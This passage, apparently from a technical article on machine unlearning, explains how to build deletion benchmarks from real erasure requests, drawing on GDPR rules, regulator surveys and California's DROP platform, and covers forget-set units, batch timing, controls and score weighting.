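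Someone with access to the model both before and after unlearning can mount a different kind of attack by comparing the model's confidence on a record. A large change suggests that the record was deleted. Grimes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this comparison often reveals more than an ordinary attack, and that the effect is stronger after full retraining than after approximate unlearning.

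*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a newer attack that sorts examples into forgotten, retained and unseen groups. U-LiRA models only the forgotten and unseen groups. The new attack uses one rule for all examples, although the paper suggests it could be extended to test them individually.

The paper tested the attack on a small language model, Pythia-70m, trained on film reviews. It measured success with the F1 score (maximum 100), which combines the share of forgotten examples the attack finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For forgotten examples, the score was 71 after full retraining, 60 after NPO and 56 after gradient ascent.

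A retrained model alone contains no information about which of the examples it never saw were in the original training set, so the attack presumably also uses the original model. If it does, even an unlearned model that perfectly matched the retrained one would not protect people from someone who had saved the original model's outputs.

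## Building a benchmark from real erasure requests

A method's score depends on which data researchers delete, so a benchmark for real requests should be based on what people ask to have erased. Regulators, data brokers and search engines have published some figures on erasure requests, but nobody seems to have published any on requests aimed at trained models. A benchmark designer therefore has to use the existing figures and say which choices are guesses.

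### Erasure and rectification

European law gives people one right to have their data erased and another to have it corrected. Both come from *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 17, a person can ask an organisation to erase their personal data on any of these grounds:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
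- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects to the use, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.
- The organisation processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the organisation to erase it.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

The organisation can still refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty, public health, legal claims, or archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair. A request can cover one database row or thousands of files, depending on how much data the organisation holds about that person.

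Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected. Inaccuracy is not itself a ground for erasure, so a patient whose file lists a harmless mole as a melanoma would normally ask for a correction. Article 18 lets the patient restrict the use of the disputed data while the organisation checks its accuracy.

Erasure and correction call for different targets. After an erasure, unlearning should match a model trained on the retain set. After a correction, the record stays in the training set with new contents, so the model to match is

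$$A\big(D_r\cup D_f'\big),$$

where $D_f'$ holds the corrected versions of the records in $D_f$. As the vote among 100 dog photos showed, deleting wrong labels and correcting them can lead to different predictions. A benchmark that deletes wrong labels therefore represents an engineer cleaning up a dataset better than it represents a request under Article 16.

### Requests about trained models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's data protection authorities. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous under the GDPR, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. The model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant.

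The EDPB also lists measures that could help a developer justify training on personal data. Developers could wait between collecting the data and using it, which gives people time to exercise their rights. They could accept erasure requests even when none of the legal grounds applies. They could also let people report that a model has memorised or repeated their data, so that developers can look for an unlearning technique that solves the problem.

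Most people would request erasure only after seeing their data in a model's output. A forget set built from their requests would therefore consist mainly of memorised examples, unlike a random forget set.

Regulators can also order deletions. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024), their options under the opinion include ordering the erasure of certain people's data, the unlawfully processed part of a dataset, or the whole dataset and the model.

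In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the models it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. A company that destroys its model doesn't need unlearning, so these orders would matter for a benchmark only if regulators began to accept unlearning instead.

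### Who asks, and how often

The broadest survey of erasure requests is the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), in which 32 authorities asked organisations how they handle such requests. Most of the 764 organisations that answered had received no requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year.

Customers were more willing to ask for erasure than employees, job applicants and people applying for public services. Seven authorities noticed a disproportionate number of requests from vulnerable people or their parents and guardians. Most organisations either rarely refused requests or refused more than half of them, so a log of requests can differ greatly from a log of deletions.

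These organisations are not a representative sample of AI developers. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, many of which did not have to answer, and more than half of the replies came from public bodies. The combined figures also don't show how often people relied on each legal ground or how many records a typical request covered.

In California, the number of requests seems to depend heavily on how easy it is to send one. The state keeps a register of data brokers, businesses that sell personal information they did not get directly from the people concerned. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers had received no deletion requests, according to their latest disclosures.

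In January 2026 the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), where a single request goes to every registered broker. More than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). For 70% of them, at least 100 brokers had deleted data. (CalPrivacy describes this as the result of the first three months of processing, though only about two had passed.)

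People signed up in bursts. The table combines CalPrivacy's total with earlier counts from the marketing news site PPC Land, the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and Rosemblat and Andrusov's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | New sign-ups (approximate) | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to late February | 242,000 | 30,000 |
| Late February to 15 July | 103,000 | 5,000 |
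| 15 July to 7 August | 105,000 | 32,000 |
| 7 August to early October | 100,000 | 13,000 |

The second burst came around 1 August, when brokers had to start processing requests, so publicity probably contributed to it.

A DROP request concerns a person, and each broker has to find that person in its own records. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the procedure. The platform converts phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers into scrambled codes. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches. A broker that finds a match must delete all its data about the person, except exempt data. JD Supra's *California Finalizes Delete Act Regulations Enabling One-click Data Deletion* adds that this includes data the broker has inferred. If the identifiers match several people, the broker may keep their data but must not sell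 it.

Some of this data may reach AI models. *From Legislation to Reality Previewing Automated Delete Requests* notes that California now requires brokers to disclose sales of personal data to developers of generative AI. But DROP requests go to brokers, not to those developers, and don't cover information from public records.

Since a 2014 court ruling, Europeans have been able to ask Google to stop showing certain pages in searches for their name. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues studied 3.2 million web addresses from such requests in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019) and found that 1,000 requesters had generated 16% of the requests. Deletion requests to AI developers might be similarly uneven. But delisting is only a proxy for them, because it hides a link in certain searches without removing the page or changing any model trained on it.

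These sources support treating one person's data as the usual unit of deletion and testing both single requests and bursts of requests. But none of them includes a count of requests to remove data from a trained model, so a benchmark can only assume what share of requests to an AI developer would concern one person, a whole group or a set of errors.

### Choosing whose data to delete

The skin cancer dataset from earlier can show how to turn this evidence into a benchmark. Suppose its 10,000 images come from 2,000 patients at twenty hospitals, with five images per patient. The designer first writes down each request in ordinary words, such as "a patient withdraws consent" or "a hospital leaves the project". This determines the unit, which is five images for a patient and 500 for a hospital. (A request that names a song or book needs an extra step to turn the work into a forget set.)

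The benchmark should then select whole units, because images from one source tend to pull a model's parameters in similar directions. The earlier gradient calculation for linear models can be extended to show how much this matters. Let $\rho$ be the average dot product between the gradients of two images from the same unit, divided by $\sigma^2$, the average squared length of a gradient. A unit of $k$ images contains $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs, and each adds $\rho\sigma^2$ on average. If the benchmark picks units at random until it has $m$ images, and $m$ is a small share of the dataset, the expected squared length of the summed gradients is about

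$$m\sigma^2\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big].$$

For $m$ random images it is about $m\sigma^2$. Leaving the curvature aside, deleting whole units therefore moves the parameters

$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

times as far as deleting the same number of random images. With five images per patient and $\rho=0.2$, the factor is 1.3. With 500 images per hospital, it is 3.3 even if $\rho$ is only 0.02. Images from the same hospital need only resemble each other slightly for its withdrawal to be a much larger change than a random deletion.

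The designer also needs a rule for selecting units. The simplest rule gives every patient the same chance, but some groups request deletion more often. If children make up 10% of patients and a request is three times as likely for a child as for any other patient, a quarter of the requests will concern children, since $0.1\times3/(0.1\times3+0.9)=0.25$. The EDPB's findings suggest that such differences exist but don't measure them, so the designer should try several values for this ratio. The designer should also leave out requests that the organisation could lawfully refuse.

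The EDPB found that some organisations had trouble locating all the data an erasure request covered, and one assumed that emails didn't count. A benchmark can imitate an incomplete search by giving the unlearning method only four of a patient's five images. It then needs two reference models, one retrained without those four images and one retrained without any of the five. The distance between them shows how much of the request would go unmet because of the search, even if the method perfectly unlearned the four images it was given.

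### Setting the size and timing

Many benchmarks delete 10% of the training data. In the skin cancer dataset, that means 200 patients, or twenty years of requests for an organisation that receives ten a year. A realistic forget set for such an organisation would often contain a single patient.

The timing of requests also affects the size of each deletion batch. The GDPR normally gives organisations one month to respond, with up to two more if they need them, so the developer might process requests in monthly batches. If ten patients a year ask independently of one another, about 43% of months will have no requests, 36% will have one, and 20% will have two or more. California's data brokers work in 45-day cycles, which makes about eight batches a year.

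A developer with millions of users, or one that received requests through a platform like DROP, could face far larger batches. The benchmark should therefore cover a range of batch sizes, for example 1, 10 and 100 patients, plus the withdrawal of a whole hospital. To test single requests, researchers should delete one patient at a time, each from a fresh copy of the original model, and average the results. Deleting ten patients together is a different task because some of them may be each other's closest neighbours in the data.

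Requests that arrive over a year also need to be tested in sequence. Researchers apply each batch to the model from the previous round of unlearning, then compare the result with a model retrained without the data of anyone deleted so far. If people can respond to how the model changes, the sequence should include adaptive requests, which depend on earlier models. Cianfarani and Cohen cite earlier work showing that even SISA, which is exact for requests fixed in advance, loses its guarantee when requests are adaptive.

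Deleted data can also come back. Data brokers in California must delete a person's data again if they re-collect it, and the EDPB recommends that organisations keep track of erasure requests so they can reapply them after restoring a backup. A benchmark could put a deleted patient's images into a later training update and check whether the developer's system removes them before training.

### Random deletion as a control

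Random deletion is still useful in this design as the control for the other rules. For each hospital the benchmark deletes, it should also delete 500 random images and retrain. If the two displacements are about the same, the hospital's images as a group had no special influence on the model.

A larger displacement for the hospital could mean that it supplied an unusual kind of image, or just an unusual number of melanomas. A second control of 500 random images with the same mix of diagnoses as the hospital's can separate these explanations. Any remaining difference comes from something other than the labels, such as the cameras or the patients' skin tones.

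Matching the number of images matters for the unlearning methods as well as for the displacement. Many methods process the forget set in batches, so a larger set leads to more updates. A hospital has a fixed number of images, so the designer should adjust the size of the control to match. Researchers should also choose the methods' settings in the same way for every rule, or differences in tuning may look like differences between the rules.

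### What to report before any method's score

For every deletion rule, researchers should publish the displacement, the noise floor and the do-nothing baseline's score before testing a method. These figures show whether the deletions change the model enough to test unlearning methods.

A practical cut-off is about twice the noise floor, based on Wu and Lim's reason for setting random deletion aside. If a rule's displacement falls below that level, ranking methods by their progress on it would mostly reflect chance. Researchers can still use the forget set for privacy tests on individual records.

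A benchmark should report the absolute gain, meaning how much closer a method moved the model to the reference, next to the progress ratio. Wu and Lim pooled several seeds and forget sets and found that SimNPO's gain on the deleted messages was 0.337 under class deletion and 0.019 under correlated deletion. Both gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, so a table that listed only whether each method "worked" would not show that one was about 18 times as large as the other.

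Researchers should also set limits on damage in advance. Wu and Lim reject a result if accuracy on retained messages falls by more than two percentage points or the calibration error rises by more than 0.02. To pass, a method must also bring the model closer to the reference on both the deleted messages and unseen related ones.

### Testing unseen images and separate groups

A benchmark can test a model on unseen related images only if the designer sets those images aside before training the original model. In the skin cancer dataset, the designer might set aside a sixth image of each patient. The table shows one possible plan.

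| Request | Forget set | Model to match | Unseen test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient withdraws | All the patient's training images | Retrained without them | The patient's sixth image |
| A hospital leaves | All its training images | Retrained without them | Sixth images from that hospital |
| A doctor corrects diagnoses | Images with wrong labels | Retrained with corrected labels | New images of similar moles |
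| Random control | The same number of random images | Retrained without them | Unseen images closest to the deleted ones |

A patient's sixth image alone is too little to judge that patient's deletion, so the benchmark has to pool results from many patients. It should still report results separately for groups that might fare differently, such as patients with lighter and darker skin. If 90% of patients have lighter skin, a method that averages 0.70 over all patients could score 0.75 for them and only 0.25 for the 10% with darker skin.

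Averages over forget sets can mislead in the same way. Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all passed Wu and Lim's main test of class deletion. The researchers then repeated the test with three seeds and three forget sets. Gradient ascent no longer had a positive average gain. GradDiff and NPO still had one, but each exceeded the damage limits in at least one of the nine combinations. Only SimNPO kept a positive average gain and stayed within the limits every time.

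### Weighting the results

People who compare methods often want a single number, which requires a weight for each deletion rule. In an invented example, two methods have these scores:

| Method | Random deletion | Person-level deletion | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.835 | 0.73 |

Method A wins if random deletion counts for 90% of the score, and method B wins if it counts for 20%. If $w$ is the weight on random deletion, A leads when

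$$0.95w+0.40(1-w)>0.85w+0.70(1-w),$$

which is true when $w$ is above 0.75. Publishing this break-even weight is more useful than publishing either average, because readers can judge for themselves whether random deletion deserves three quarters of the weight.

Even with a complete log of requests, the designer must decide whether to weight the benchmark by requests or by records. Suppose a company receives 100 requests. Ninety each concern a single unrelated record, which random deletion represents fairly well, and the other ten each concern one person's 50 records. Counting requests gives the two groups weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so method A scores higher. Counting records gives them weights of about 0.15 and 0.85, because 500 of the 590 records belong to the ten people, so method B scores higher.

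Counting requests makes sense if every person who asks should matter equally, while counting records gives more weight to people with more data. A third option is to weight requests by the harm a failure would cause, which might put the most weight on rare but sensitive cases. Benchmark designers have to choose among these options themselves, because data on past requests can't show which weighting is right.

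The scores also have to mean the same thing under each rule. If the example used tug-of-war scores, method A might have left the model unchanged and still ranked first with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Progress scores avoid this problem, but the average should exclude scores from any rule whose displacement is close to the noise floor.

### Costs, private logs and tuning

Retraining takes most of the compute. A benchmark with four deletion rules, ten forget sets per rule and three seeds needs 120 retrained reference models, while one with a single random forget set and one seed needs only one. All the methods can share these references, so adding another method requires no further retraining.

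With Wu and Lim's median displacements, progress scores under random deletion would need about 186 times as many runs to be as precise as those under class deletion, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs. A benchmark needs fewer runs if it ranks methods on deletion rules that change the model more, and uses random deletion to measure displacement and test privacy.

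For requests from single patients, researchers can save computation by training many models on random halves of the patients and using each model as a reference for every patient not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues reused models in a similar way to test individual images. But because each model trains on only half the data, each patient's data probably influences it more than it would influence a model trained on the full dataset.

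Request logs are hard to share because they reveal who asked for deletion. Removing the names may not be enough when an organisation receives fewer than ten requests a year, since age and the month of the request could identify a patient. Several organisations could pool their counts and publish only each request's unit, approximate size and type. Some will have little to contribute, as the EDPB found organisations that couldn't say how many requests they had refused.

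An unlearning benchmark could also publish synthetic requests that follow the patterns in a private log. Rosemblat and Andrusov describe a similar use of synthetic data in a test version of DROP, where brokers can practise before they connect to the real system. Synthetic requests would preserve only the patterns that someone had thought to measure, so they would lose any unnoticed link between requests, such as a family withdrawing together.

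Developers can also optimize for a published mix of requests. If random deletion has a weight of 0.9 and person-level deletion 0.1, an improvement on random deletion raises the total nine times as much as an equal improvement on person-level deletion. Developers would have a reason to neglect the harder task even if they knew that their own users made a different mix of requests. Benchmark designers can limit this by keeping the test forget sets secret, replacing them regularly and reporting results under several mixes.

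Designers can also unintentionally favour a method by replacing forget sets that give awkward results. Wu and Lim guard against this by taking eligible targets in an order set by a hash, a function that scrambles their names. When they repeat an experiment with a new seed, they keep the same targets even if one has become difficult.

Careful tuning on one set of requests may still not carry over to another. Wu and Lim chose settings for SimNPO on one small model, and the method met their criteria with those settings on 19 of 20 models for the bank messages. They tuned it again for CLINC150 on development data, but could not establish that it brought the model closer to the reference on average across 48 deleted types of request.
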